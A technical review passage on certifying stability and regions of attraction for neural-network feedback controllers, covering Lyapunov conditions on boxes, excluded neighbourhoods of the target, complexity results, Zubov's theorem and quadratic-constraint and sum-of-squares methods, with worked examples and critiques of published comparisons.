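A decrease condition verified over a box certifies only an invariant set inside it, because a state that starts elsewhere in the box may leave, as in the earlier corner example. In the polynomial system of Yarbrough and colleagues that has no polynomial Lyapunov function, such a state can travel far outside the box. The equations are dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂, and the box extends from −10 to 10 in both coordinates. At (10, 5), x₁ increases at a rate of −10 + 50 = 40, so the state leaves through the right-hand side. Solving the equations shows that x₁ rises to about 109 before decreasing. From the corner (10, 10), it reaches about 8,100.

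Every trajectory of this system converges to the origin, but a method that checks V only inside the box can't establish this because the check doesn't extend to x₁ = 109. Trajectories that start in 35% of the box leave it, so a check confined to the box can certify at most the other 65%. A particular V may certify much less. For example, V = ln(1 + x₁²) + x₂² decreases along trajectories everywhere except at the origin, but its largest sublevel set inside the box covers only 12% of the box's area.

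Yarbrough and colleagues count the entire box as certified, and say this typically gives a much larger volume than methods that certify a sublevel set. Their three tests cover the Lyapunov conditions inside the box, but none checks whether trajectories stay there. The tests therefore do not prove their claim about the box, although it is true for this system.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli set out how to get from a verified box to a certified region in discrete time:

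1. Prove that V falls everywhere in the box except at the origin.
2. Find a larger box that contains every state the system can reach in one step from the first box.
3. Compute c, the minimum of V over the ring between the two boxes.
4. Certify the states in the first box where V is below c.

A trajectory that starts in this set can't step into the ring, because V is at least c there, while V starts below c and decreases at each step. It can't jump over the ring either, because the larger box contains every possible next state. So it remains in the set and converges.

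The certified region can be much smaller than the verified box. On the pendulum, Ledesma Martin and Pauli verify a box with an area of 576, but the average certified area is between 25 and 132, depending on the type of Lyapunov function. When they extend the box as far as the proof allows, two types reach almost the same average half-width, 28.2 and 27.2, but have average certified areas of 821 and 324.

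Shi and colleagues use a box of the same size for the same pendulum and certify 505 of its 576 units of area. As in the α,β-CROWN tutorial, they let the region touch the edge of the box. Their controller and Lyapunov function also differ, so this criterion may not be the only reason for the larger area.

Some quadratic constraints raise the same problem because they hold only in part of the state space. La Bella and colleagues describe a method for systems with saturated signals in which the constraint holds inside a polytope. One matrix inequality ensures that V decreases there, and a second keeps the certified region, an ellipsoid, inside the polytope.

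### The excluded neighbourhood of the origin

Most numerical methods exclude a neighbourhood of the target, and its size varies widely. Yarbrough and colleagues put its radius at about 0.1 for the two-stage method of Li and colleagues, 0.01 for LyZNet and 0.0001 for Fossil, two tools that use the solver dReal. They report 0.000001 for their own tool.

A check that excludes a small region around the target can succeed even when the target is unstable. An example is dx/dt = 0.0025x − x³ with V = x²/2. The rate of change of V is x²(0.0025 − x²), which is negative whenever |x| > 0.05. A check that excludes points within 0.1 of the origin therefore succeeds, but the origin is unstable, and trajectories settle at 0.05 or −0.05. A check that excludes only points within 0.01 would find the violation.

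The guarantee also depends on the shape of the hole. Trajectories can't leave the inner sublevel set that Li and colleagues exclude, but they may leave a ball or a box, since V can rise inside. In continuous time, they still end up in the smallest sublevel set that contains the hole, if that set lies within the certified region. Control theorists call this weaker guarantee practical stability, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli say it is the most their certificates can provide.

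Measuring these holes by volume makes them look smaller than they are. In the cart-pole example of Li and colleagues, the hole takes up 0.003% of the certified region's volume, which in four dimensions is about 7% of the region's width along each axis. For the six-state systems, none of their 50 million sample points landed in the hole, so they list its volume as zero. The planar quadrotor's final box has a volume of about 4.2 billion. If the points were spread evenly at random over that box, a hole with a volume of 250 would have a 5% chance of containing none of them. Such a hole would have more than four times the volume of the entire region that Shi and colleagues certify for their planar quadrotor.

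A separate local argument can close the gap. In continuous time, it goes as follows:

1. Write the closed loop near the origin as dx/dt = Ax + r(x), where A is its linear approximation and r(x) is the remainder.
2. Check that the linear part is stable, and solve AᵀP + PA = −I for P, where I is the identity matrix.
3. Find a number γ such that |r(x)| ≤ γ|x|² near the origin.
4. Use W = xᵀPx as a second Lyapunov function. Its rate of change is at most −|x|² + 2γp|x|³, where p is the largest eigenvalue of P, and this is negative for 0 < |x| < 1/(2γp).
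5. Take a sublevel set of W inside that ball, and within the neighbourhood where the bound on r(x) holds. Check that it contains the set where the main proof leaves the trajectories.

This argument works right up to the origin without a fixed numerical margin because the cubic term shrinks faster than the quadratic one. For the earlier example dx/dt = −x + x³, A is −1 and P is 1/2. Since γ = 0.5 is large enough for |x| up to 0.5, the argument covers that whole interval, which extends well beyond the 0.023 that the grid check could not cover. For dx/dt = 0.0025x − x³, the argument correctly fails at the second step because the linear part is unstable.

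A ReLU controller may have a kink at the target, so no single linear approximation exists there. One remedy is to find a W that works for all the linear pieces that meet at that point. Of the tools above, LyZNet comes closest to building in this argument, since Yarbrough and colleagues describe it as combining a quadratic Lyapunov function with a neural one.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

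The ratio of two certified volumes measures the difference between two proof methods only if both methods use the same plant, controller, input limit, time model and domain, and give guarantees of the same strength.

Systems with the same name can differ in their equations as well as their parameters. Shi and colleagues use the path-tracking model given earlier, whose last term can be written as v cos θ/(r − v sin θ). Ledesma Martin and Pauli use v cos θ/(r − d) instead, where d is the distance from the path. The speed, radius, vehicle length and steering limit match, but the certified areas are not directly comparable because the equations differ.

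Methods that train their own controllers can't share a controller, but they can still use the same input limit. Simulation can give a separate estimate of each controller's true region.

Shi and colleagues certify discrete-time systems with steps of 0.05 or 0.01 seconds, while Li and colleagues certify the continuous-time equations. A proof for one time model does not carry over to the other, and the two models differ more at higher speeds. At 120 radians per second, the edge of the largest pendulum box, the rod turns 6 radians in one 0.05-second step, almost a full revolution.

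On the cart-pole, as on the planar quadrotor, the choice of box can decide a comparison. The box of Shi and colleagues has a volume of 16, and the average region of Li and colleagues has a volume of 306. Even certifying the entire box would give a region smaller by a factor of 19, so only the remaining factor of about 17 in the 330-fold ratio could reflect how much of its box the earlier method certified.

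The regions must also have the same type of guarantee, established in the same way. A sublevel set is not comparable with a box that nobody has shown to be invariant, and convergence to the target is a stronger result than ending near it. The 150,000-fold ratio for the planar quadrotor fails four of the six conditions. The controllers, time models and boxes differ, and the larger region has passed only a search for counterexamples, while the smaller one has a formal proof.

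## What theory says about cost and conservatism

Some limits on computing time and on the size of the certified region follow from theorems, so they hold on every benchmark. No stability test is likely to be fast on every closed loop. An exact description of the region of attraction exists, but an entire class of Lyapunov functions can fail to prove that a stable system is stable.

### Hardness with one neuron

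A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for thousands of combinatorial puzzles for which nobody has found one. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1997), in *Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems*, prove that deciding asymptotic stability is NP-hard for systems of the form

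x⁺ = (A₀ + ν(cᵀx) A₁) x,

where x⁺ is the next state and ν is a single neuron, for example a tanh.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a stability question. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to n variables satisfies all m clauses, such as "a or b or not c".

1. Build two matrices of zeros and ones from the puzzle. If it has a solution, some sequence of n + 2 of these matrices stretches a certain vector by a factor of m. If it has none, no such sequence stretches any vector by more than m − 1.
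2. Scale both matrices down so that a stretch of m still means growth, but a stretch of m − 1 means decay.
3. Add n + 2 memory states that take turns as the neuron's input. A large positive value selects one matrix and a large negative value selects the other, so the signs of the initial memory states set the sequence, which then repeats forever.

If the puzzle has a solution, some starting state never decays. Otherwise every trajectory converges. A fast stability test would therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

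*Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) cites this result as showing that deciding stability is NP-hard even with one neuron. That is right, but the neuron's output multiplies the state, so the plant is not linear. The systems are also large. A puzzle with 10 variables and 40 clauses needs 463 states, so the theorem does not establish how hard the problem is for two-state pendulums.

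Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, proves that global asymptotic stability is undecidable even for a linear plant with a ReLU controller, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly in finite time on every instance. The proof uses a result by Blondel, Bournez and colleagues that stability is undecidable for linear systems whose states are clipped to the range from −1 to 1. Two ReLU neurons reproduce the clipping exactly, because clip(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1. Because stability is undecidable, no formula can predict how large a semidefinite program must be to find a certificate.

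These results concern convergence from every state, but the problem is still hard when only states near the target are considered. *Complexity of Ten Decision Problems in Continuous Time Dynamical Systems* (2012) shows that local asymptotic stability is NP-hard to decide for trigonometric differential equations of degree four.

### Checking a given Lyapunov function

Checking a candidate V is easier than deciding stability, but it is still hard in the worst case. Yarbrough and colleagues argue that when V is a ReLU network, checking positivity and checking decrease are both co-NP-complete. This means that each is as hard as any problem in co-NP, the class of problems where every "no" answer has a short proof. Here, that proof is a counterexample.

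For the decrease condition, the proof starts from a known hard question, whether a quadratic function is nonnegative anywhere in a polytope. It uses each term of the quadratic as one component of the dynamics, with a V that has slope 1 in every coordinate on that polytope. The rate of change of V there is the sum of these terms, the original quadratic, so finding a counterexample to the decrease condition answers the hard question.

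The published argument covers only one linear region and doesn't show that V can be positive and decreasing in all the others. A different construction avoids this problem. It uses V = |x₁| + … + |xₙ|, which a ReLU network represents exactly, and the dynamics dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ q(x), where q(x) is the sum of Mⱼₖ xⱼ² xₖ² over all pairs j, k. V then changes at the rate −V(x) q(x), so it decreases everywhere away from the origin exactly when q is positive there. Deciding whether this holds for a general matrix M is co-NP-hard. Completeness is less certain for general nonlinear dynamics, because it also requires every failure to have a counterexample that is short to write down and quick to check.

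### Why hard problems often get solved anyway

If a problem is NP-hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every instance correctly unless P = NP. This is a worst-case result, so typical instances may still be solvable quickly. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *A survey of computational complexity results in systems and control*, warn against giving up on a problem because it is NP-hard. They point out that branch and bound takes exponential time in the worst case but is fairly fast on many practical problems.

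In Korda's experiments, the semidefinite program certified every stable system tested, with up to 50 states, even though the general problem is undecidable. Korda suggests that worst-case analysis may be unsuitable here. However, the test systems may have been unusually easy. Each started from a plant matrix scaled to shrink every vector, and a change of coordinates then hid this property. Systems whose controller has to stabilise an unstable plant lack this advantage.

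### What drives the cost of each family

For methods that use semidefinite programming, computing time depends mainly on the size of the matrices. With a quadratic V and quadratic constraints, the matrix has roughly one row per state and one per neuron, so the 64-neuron pendulum controller of Yin and colleagues needs fewer than 70 rows. In Korda's tests with ten states, solving took 0.6 seconds with 10 neurons, 3.9 seconds with 200 and 59 seconds with 500. These times exclude how long the modelling software took to prepare the problem, which was sometimes longer than the solver took.

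The size of a sum-of-squares program grows with the degree of the polynomials as well as the number of variables. To write a polynomial of degree 2d in N variables as a sum of squares, the solver needs a matrix with (N + d)!/(N! d!) rows, one for each monomial of degree up to d. In Korda's formulation, N counts the states, inputs and neuron outputs twice, once for the current step and once for the next.

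| System | N | Rows, degree 2 | Rows, degree 4 | Rows, degree 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, no network | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Two states, 12 neurons, one input | 30 | 31 | 496 | 5,456 |
| Ten states, 500 neurons, ten inputs | 1,040 | 1,041 | 542,361 | 189 million |

Higher degrees are therefore practical only for small networks, or with a selection of monomials that leaves most of them out.

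The computation needed for enumeration depends on the number of linear regions. In a network with p inputs, a layer of N neurons can cut each existing region into at most 1 + N + … + C(N, p) pieces, where C(N, p) is the number of ways to choose p of the N neurons. Multiplying these limits over the layers gives an upper bound on the total number of regions. Yarbrough and colleagues cite Hanin and Rolnick's result that the expected number for random networks with m neurons in total grows only as m^p/p!. The table compares both figures with the region counts that Yarbrough and colleagues found.

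| Network | p | Layers | Upper bound | m^p/p! | Regions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V for a two-state polynomial system | 2 | 8, 8 | 1,369 | 128 | 73 |
| V for the Lorenz system | 3 | 24, 24 | 5.4 million | 18,432 | 10,868 |
| V for the two-link arm | 4 | 14, 14, 14 | 3.2 billion | 129,654 | 3,010 |
| V for the ten-node epidemic | 10 | 8, 8, 8 | 17 million | 17 million | 107 |
| Eight-input network without dynamics | 8 | 256, 256 | 1.8 × 10²⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 6.4 million |

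The formula for the number of regions in a random network is close in two and three dimensions but far too high beyond that. It describes a rate of growth for random networks, whereas these networks are trained, often narrow, and restricted to a box. The number of regions alone doesn't determine verification time, because each region still needs its own proof. The arm's V took about twelve times as long to verify as the Lorenz V, though it has less than a third as many regions.

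The computation needed for branch and bound grows with the number of pieces. For smooth functions, linear bounds on a piece of width w have an error proportional to w². The decrease to be proved typically shrinks like |x|² near the target, so the pieces must shrink in proportion to |x|. As a rough estimate, each halving of the excluded hole's radius then adds about the same number of pieces. Reducing the radius from 0.1 to 10⁻⁶ takes about 17 halvings.

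A thinner margin takes more computation to verify. If V decreases half as fast everywhere, the pieces have to be 1.4 times narrower in every direction. That doubles the number of pieces in two dimensions, but multiplies it by 8 in six dimensions and by 64 in twelve. If V's rate of change reaches zero somewhere, splitting may never finish, and Yarbrough and colleagues acknowledge that their branch and bound has no worst-case limit on its running time.

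### Zubov's theorem

An ordinary Lyapunov function proves that some set lies inside the region of attraction. Zubov's theorem adds conditions that make the set exactly equal to it. As Li and colleagues state it, suppose a continuously differentiable function W on a set A satisfies the following conditions:

- W(0) = 0, and 0 < W(x) < 1 at every other state in A.
- W(x) approaches 1 as x approaches the boundary of A or goes to infinity.
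- ∇W(x)·g(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)) throughout A, for some function Ψ that is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere.

Then A is the whole region of attraction. For dx/dt = −x + x³, the function W = x² works, with Ψ = 2x². W reaches 1 at x = ±1, the boundary of the region of attraction.

There is also an explicit solution, W(x) = tanh(a∫|φ(t, x)|² dt), where φ(t, x) is the trajectory from x and a is any positive constant. The integral adds up the squared distance from the target over all time, so it is finite for trajectories that converge quickly enough and infinite for those that stay away. With a = 1, the example gives W = x²/(2 − x²), which again reaches 1 at ±1. However, evaluating W requires knowing the trajectories.

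A trained neural network can approximate W, but the set it certifies is smaller than A, partly because of how the network is built. The network of Li and colleagues ends in a sigmoid, which never reaches 1, so they have to certify a set V ≤ c with c below 1. With W = x² and c = 0.9, this gives |x| ≤ 0.949. In six dimensions, a loss of 5% along each axis would remove 27% of the volume.

The equation also makes the boundary difficult, because its right-hand side goes to zero as W approaches 1, so the margin vanishes at the edge of the region as well as at the target. If the learned function's rate of change is off by up to 0.05 in the example, the decrease is certain only for |x| between 0.16 and 0.987. The uncertified area is thin at the outer edge but large around the target. Finally, Li and colleagues retrain the network on counterexamples to make it verifiable, which can move it away from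 Zubov's solution, although they add a penalty to limit this.

### A stable system with no polynomial Lyapunov function

Zubov's W need not be a polynomial, and some systems are globally stable even though no polynomial Lyapunov function proves it. One is the earlier example of trajectories leaving a box, dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂, which Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo devised. The function V = ln(1 + x₁²) + x₂² proves that it is globally stable. Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018) show in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* that no polynomial can do the same. A trajectory that starts at (k, 2k) reaches (e^(2(k−1)), 2) after a time of ln k. From (10, 20), x₁ climbs to about 66 million in 2.3 time units. As k grows, a polynomial V increases only like a power of k at the starting point but exponentially at the later one, so for large k it would have to rise along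 the trajectory, whereas a Lyapunov function must fall. The same argument rules out ratios of polynomials.

The failure comes from behaviour far from the origin and disappears on a bounded domain. In the box from −10 to 10, the quadratic V = 0.0675x₁² + x₂² decreases everywhere in the set V < 6.75 except at the origin. This set is an ellipse that fits inside the box and covers 20% of it. The logarithmic function, which proves global stability, certifies only 12% of the box.

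*Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) cites a result by Peet: if a polynomial system converges exponentially fast on a bounded region around its target, it has a polynomial Lyapunov function on that region. Korda proves a similar result for polynomial plants with neural controllers, under a slightly stronger assumption. Neither result gives the required degree of the Lyapunov function. Ahmadi and El Khadir describe a family of degree-five systems for which this degree has no upper limit, although each system has a simple Lyapunov function that is a ratio of two polynomials.

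Without exponential convergence, polynomials can fail even close to the target. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, prove this for a two-state system of degree three with integer coefficients, and a computer has checked their main result. In polar coordinates the system is

dr/dt = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ), dθ/dt = r².

The state circles the origin, moving outward in some directions and inward in others, and ends each turn closer to the origin. The Lyapunov function V = r² exp(−5 sin 2θ) decreases throughout, but its level curves extend 148 times as far along one diagonal as along the other. Polynomials of any degree vary too gently with the angle to serve as Lyapunov functions for this system. A ratio of polynomials can serve as one, and such a ratio exists for every stable system whose terms all have the same degree.

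### Three sources of conservatism

In these examples, the loss comes from the certificate class, since the system is stable but no permitted function can prove it. Sum-of-squares programming restricts the class further. It accepts a polynomial as nonnegative only if it finds a sum of squares of limited degree, and some nonnegative polynomials can't be written that way. A faster computer doesn't reduce this loss unless the user also allows a richer class.

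Relaxing the network causes a different kind of loss. Consider x⁺ = 1.5x − tanh x, whose region of attraction is |x| < 1.915. A common constraint requires only that the output of tanh lie between 0 and its input. This allows an output of 0, which gives the unstable system x⁺ = 1.5x, so no Lyapunov function can certify any region. Restricting the analysis to |x| ≤ 1.9 gives a tighter bound, because the output is then at least 0.503 times the input in magnitude. It follows that |x⁺| ≤ 0.997|x|, which certifies 99% of the region. Branch and bound similarly tightens its relaxation with every split, so it can reduce this loss by using more computing time.

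A ReLU neuron needs no relaxation in a sum-of-squares program, because the conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0 hold only when y = ReLU(z). Tanh has no exact description of this kind. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) proposes activation functions that resemble it and do have one. This removes the relaxation, but only for controllers that use them.

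The solver's tolerance can shrink the certified region even when the class is rich enough and the network description is exact. In one experiment, Detailleur and colleagues enlarged a certified region step by step for a ReLU controller with two states. The run stopped at the seventh iteration because the solver classified the next problem as infeasible at its numerical tolerance. The final boundary may therefore depend as much on the solver as on the system. The starting guess also affected the result, and Detailleur and colleagues think it explains the region's shape.

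Solver tolerance can also let an invalid certificate pass. Korda notes that the certificates hold only up to the solver's floating-point error, so a matrix that should have no negative eigenvalues may have a slightly negative one. Rechecking the result in exact arithmetic would show whether the certificate is valid, but the solution may first need a small margin, which can again shrink the certified region.

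## Quadratic-constraint certificates compared on a fixed controller

When the controller is fixed, any difference in the size of the certified region comes from the proofs. Quadratic constraints suit this comparison because one can add or remove a constraint and solve the problem again. Most later work of this type starts from the method of Yin and colleagues.

### From a network to a matrix inequality

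Given a linear plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu and a trained network, the method searches for a quadratic Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx. The description below assumes a tanh network without biases and a target at the origin.

1. Isolate the activations. Let vᵢ be the input of neuron i and wᵢ its output. Everything else in the network is multiplication by fixed weights, so the control input and all the vᵢ are linear functions of the state and the wᵢ. The only nonlinear relation left is wᵢ = tanh(vᵢ).
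2. Choose a number δ and assume that every first-layer input lies between −δ and δ.
3. Propagate this interval through the network. The first-layer outputs lie between −tanh δ and tanh δ. A second-layer input is a weighted sum of these outputs, so its size is at most tanh δ times the sum of the absolute weights. The same calculation gives a bound v̄ᵢ for every neuron in every later layer.
4. Replace each tanh by a sector. For |v| ≤ v̄, the graph of tanh lies between the lines w = αv and w = v, where α = tanh(v̄)/v̄. As a quadratic constraint, this is (w − αv)(v − w) ≥ 0.
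5. Search for a matrix P and one multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 per neuron such that V(x⁺) − V(x) + Σ λᵢ(wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(vᵢ − wᵢ) < 0 for all x and w that are not both zero.
6. Require the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 to lie where the sectors hold. If Wᵢ is the row of weights that feeds first-layer neuron i, the condition is WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ ≤ δ².

The inequality in step 5 must hold for every w, including many that the network cannot produce. For the outputs it does produce, the sum is nonnegative, so V must decrease. The left-hand side is a quadratic form in x and w whose coefficients depend linearly on P and the λᵢ. Requiring its matrix to be negative definite is therefore a linear matrix inequality, which a semidefinite solver can solve. The solver handles steps 5 and 6 together and minimises the trace of P to enlarge the ellipsoid. Step 6 only needs to check the first layer because the bounds on later layers follow from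 it.

A larger δ widens the strip that must contain the ellipsoid but loosens the sectors. Yin and colleagues suggest trying a range of values and keeping the one that gives the largest ellipsoid. For targets away from the origin, they centre each sector on the neuron's input and output at the target.

### One neuron, worked by hand

In the closed loop x⁺ = 1.1x − 0.5 tanh(x), the state would grow by 10% at every step without the tanh term. The loop has two equilibria besides the origin, at x = ±4.9995, where 0.1x = 0.5 tanh(x). Trajectories that start between these two converge to the origin, and those that start beyond them diverge.

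Tanh also satisfies a global sector, in which w lies between 0 and v for every input. With V = x² and α = 0, the coefficient of x² in step 5 is 1.1² − 1 = 0.21 whatever the multiplier is, which is positive, so the inequality fails and the method certifies nothing. As in the earlier example with 1.5x, the global sector allows w = 0, which leaves an unstable system.

With δ = 3, the local sector has α = 0.332. The left-hand side of step 5 becomes

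(0.21 − αλ)x² + ((1 + α)λ − 1.1)xw + (0.25 − λ)w².

Choosing λ = 0.826 removes the middle term and leaves −0.064x² − 0.576w², which is negative. This certifies |x| ≤ 3. The table below gives the results for other values of δ. Its last column, 1.1 − 0.5α, is the largest factor by which |x| can be multiplied in one step under the sector bound.

| δ | α | Largest factor per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.719 |
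| 3 | 0.332 | 0.934 |
| 4.9 | 0.204 | 0.998 |
| 5.1 | 0.196 | 1.002 |

The proof works as long as α is above 0.2, which means tanh(δ)/δ > 0.2. The two sides are equal at the two outer equilibria, so the certified region can come as close to the true one as the solver's precision allows. The sector bound does not shrink the region further because the line w = αx meets the graph of tanh at both ends of the interval, so the real neuron reaches the worst case that the sector allows.

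### Why more neurons cause more conservatism

The same closed loop can be written with two neurons, as x⁺ = 1.1x − tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(x). Its behaviour is unchanged, but each neuron now has its own sector. These sectors allow the first tanh to be as small as αx while the second is as large as x, which gives x⁺ = (1.6 − α)x. Proving stability therefore requires α > 0.6, or δ below about 1.51. No certificate based on these sectors can cover more than 30% of the true region.

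The sectors miss the fact that both neurons receive the same input and so must have the same output. A constraint on the pair restores it. Since the slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, any two neurons satisfy

(wᵢ − wⱼ)((vᵢ − vⱼ) − (wᵢ − wⱼ)) ≥ 0.

When the inputs are equal, this reduces to −(wᵢ − wⱼ)² ≥ 0, which forces the outputs to be equal and recovers the whole region. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) combines sector and slope constraints in this way across neurons with the same activation function. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of neurons, reaching 2,016 for a network of 64.

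Interval propagation adds a separate loss in deeper networks. If a second-layer neuron receives tanh(x) − tanh(x), its input is always zero, but step 3 gives it a bound of 2 tanh δ. The effect grows with the width of the layer. If δ = 0.1 and a second-layer neuron has 32 incoming weights of size 0.3, its bound is 0.96 and its α is only 0.78, compared with 0.997 in the first layer. The bound is attained only if all 32 first-layer neurons reach their extremes at once, with signs that match the weights, which may never happen when only two states drive them.

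### The pendulum and the car

Yin and colleagues test the method on the pendulum and the car described earlier, with 64 tanh neurons in each controller. They sample the pendulum every 0.02 seconds. The method requires a linear plant, so they write sin θ as θ − q and treat q as a perturbation. For |θ| ≤ 0.73, or 42°, q lies between 0 and 0.087θ and its slope lies between 0 and 0.255. They model the torque limit as another sector constraint, whose lower slope is the limit divided by the largest torque the network could output under the interval bounds.

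Yin and colleagues set δ = 0.1 for the pendulum, so the first layer is almost linear throughout the certified region. As required, the ellipse fits between the lines θ = ±0.73 and inside the strips where the first-layer inputs are at most 0.1. They plot the ellipse among simulated trajectories but report neither its area nor the solving time. The pendulum example therefore shows that the method works but provides no figures for comparison with later methods.

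The car example has numerical results. Its proof must also cover the steering errors described earlier. These errors depend on past steering commands, so a constraint on a single time step can't describe them. Yin and colleagues use an integral quadratic constraint, which passes the signals through a filter with memory and requires a quadratic expression in the filter's output to have a nonnegative sum over time. They use the "hard" form, in which the sum must be nonnegative up to every time step, because the Lyapunov argument adds up the decrease from the start to an arbitrary time.

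The same tool can tighten the description of the neurons. A sector constraint applies to each time step separately, so it allows a neuron to respond differently to the same input at different times. The off-by-one constraint links each step to the one before. Let gₖ = vₖ − wₖ be the gap between a neuron's input and output at step k, and set it to zero before the first step. If the slope of the activation function lies between 0 and 1, the running sum of wₖ(gₖ − gₖ₋₁) is never negative.

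Suppose a neuron receives the input 1 at three successive steps and outputs 1, 0.8 and 1. All three outputs satisfy the local sector for |v| ≤ 1. The terms of the sum are 0, 0.16 and −0.2, which add up to −0.04, so the off-by-one constraint rules this sequence out.

Yin and colleagues analyse the car with sector constraints alone and then with the off-by-one constraint added, using δ = 0.6 both times. The volumes and α values in the table follow from their figures.

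| | Sectors only | With off-by-one constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of P | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Determinant of P⁻¹ | 3.2 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁶ |
| Volume of the certified region | 2,800 | 5,200 |
| Largest δ with a solution | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| First-layer α at that δ | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Extra states for the neurons | 0 | 64 |

The volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant of P⁻¹, so it grows by a factor of 1.85, or about 17% along each of the four axes. Yin and colleagues describe the volume as proportional to the determinant itself, which would make the gain 3.4-fold.

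Comparing the two at a δ of 0.6 may understate the benefit of the off-by-one constraint, because 0.6 is close to the upper limit for sectors alone but less than half the upper limit with the constraint added. Comparing the best result from each would require choosing δ separately, as Yin and colleagues recommend.

Certifying this larger region requires storing the previous gap of every neuron, which adds 64 states to the car's four and increases P from 10 free entries to 2,346, not counting any states for the steering error. P now defines an ellipsoid over all these states, and the certified region is the slice where the added states are zero. Yin and colleagues say that the extra states lengthen the computation but give no times, so the paper doesn't show whether the larger region takes seconds or hours more to compute.

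### A faster test for positive systems

*Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami, 2025) reports larger regions and better scaling than the method of Yin and colleagues. Its results apply only to positive systems, in which coordinates that start at zero or above never become negative. Chemical concentrations and population sizes meet this condition, but a pendulum's angle does not because it can swing from positive to negative.

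Positive systems allow a much simpler stability test. Aizerman conjectured that if linear feedback u = sy stabilises a system for every slope s in some range, then so does any nonlinear feedback whose graph stays between the lines with the extreme slopes. The conjecture is false in general but true for positive systems. The test therefore checks only two matrices, one for each extreme slope. The system must be positive at the lower slope and stable at the upper slope. The test treats the whole network as a single function from y to u, so it doesn't need a multiplier for each neuron.

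The one numerical example has the plant

dx₁/dt = −7x₁ + 5x₂ + u, dx₂/dt = 6x₁ + x₂ + 2u, y = x₁ + x₂.

The controller is a network trained to imitate a PID controller. The test allows slopes from −3 to −1.276, and the network stays within this range for y up to 12.2. A trajectory that starts with y below 12.2 may still rise above it, so Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues shrink the set of starting states to y ≤ 5.12. They also try a quadratic Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx, raising its level for as long as V decreases at sampled points on the boundary, which gives the set xᵀPx ≤ 32.

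| Method | Reach along the x₂ axis | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Slope test for positive systems | 5.1 | 0.0005 s |
| Quadratic V with sampled boundary | 9.0 | 5.45 s |
| Method of Yin and colleagues | 3.9 | 1.03 s |

The slope test is about 2,000 times as fast as the older method and reaches further along this axis. However, it covers only starting states with no negative coordinates, while the older method's ellipse extends in every direction and its proof doesn't use positivity. Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues don't report which δ they used for the older method, although the size of its ellipse depends on that choice.

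The slope test could have certified a larger set than the one reported. Its proof uses the function x₁ + 2.4x₂, which decreases along trajectories as long as y ≤ 12.2. The set where this function is at most 12.2 lies inside that range, so trajectories can't leave it. Its area is 31, compared with 13 for the reported set.

Their largest region, the set xᵀPx ≤ 32, has an area of about 84 within the positive quadrant, but it has the weakest support because it rests on samples instead of a proof. Even a proof that V decreases on the boundary would show only that trajectories stay inside, not that they converge. The algorithm also tests smaller levels before it reaches 32, but again only by sampling. A grid check like that of Richards and colleagues could cover the gaps between samples, and would take little computation with only two states.

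The set also extends to the state (16.1, 0), where y is well above 12.2. The matrix inequality behind V no longer applies above that value, so only the samples support the claim that V decreases there. Lowering the level from 32 to 18.4 keeps y within the limit, and the matrix inequality then proves convergence throughout the set. The area falls from 84 to 48, which is still 3.7 times the area of the region obtained from the slope test.

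The larger set may still be correct. If the network's output crosses the critical slope at y = 12.2, the closed loop has a second equilibrium near (3.8, 8.4), where xᵀPx is about 38. That would rule out any level above 38, but not 32.

The claim of better scaling remains untested, because the paper tests only one plant, with two states, and doesn't give the size of the network. The slope test should scale well, since it needs only one pass through the network and two small matrix checks. But the quadratic version already takes five times as long as the method it is meant to improve on, and the number of boundary samples it needs would grow quickly with the number of states.

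### Tighter descriptions of the activation functions

The off-by-one constraint is the simplest member of a family that Zames and Falb introduced in 1968. *Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities* (Pauli, Gramlich and colleagues, 2021) uses the wider acausal class to make the analysis less conservative. This class can also relate a neuron's output to its later inputs.

ReLU neurons allow more constraints than tanh neurons. For a ReLU with input v and output w, both w and w − v are nonnegative. The product of any two such quantities is therefore nonnegative, even when they belong to different neurons, which gives constraints such as wᵢ(wⱼ − vⱼ) ≥ 0. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) derives all the quadratic constraints that a layer of ReLU neurons satisfies.

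Even the complete set of constraints allows both the ReLU and its mirror image, the function min(0, v), because a quadratic form has the same value at (v, w) and (−v, −w). *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (2026) describes the set as otherwise as tight as possible.

That paper adds constraints that link different time steps. On a small recurrent network, they give less conservative bounds than earlier constraints. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) does the same for a single ReLU. It reports better stability margins than Zames–Falb constraints and constraints on single time steps, "sometimes dramatically so". A stability margin measures how far one can raise a gain before the proof fails, not the certified region. The ReLU-specific constraints also can't improve the results for the pendulum or the car, because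 both controllers use tanh.

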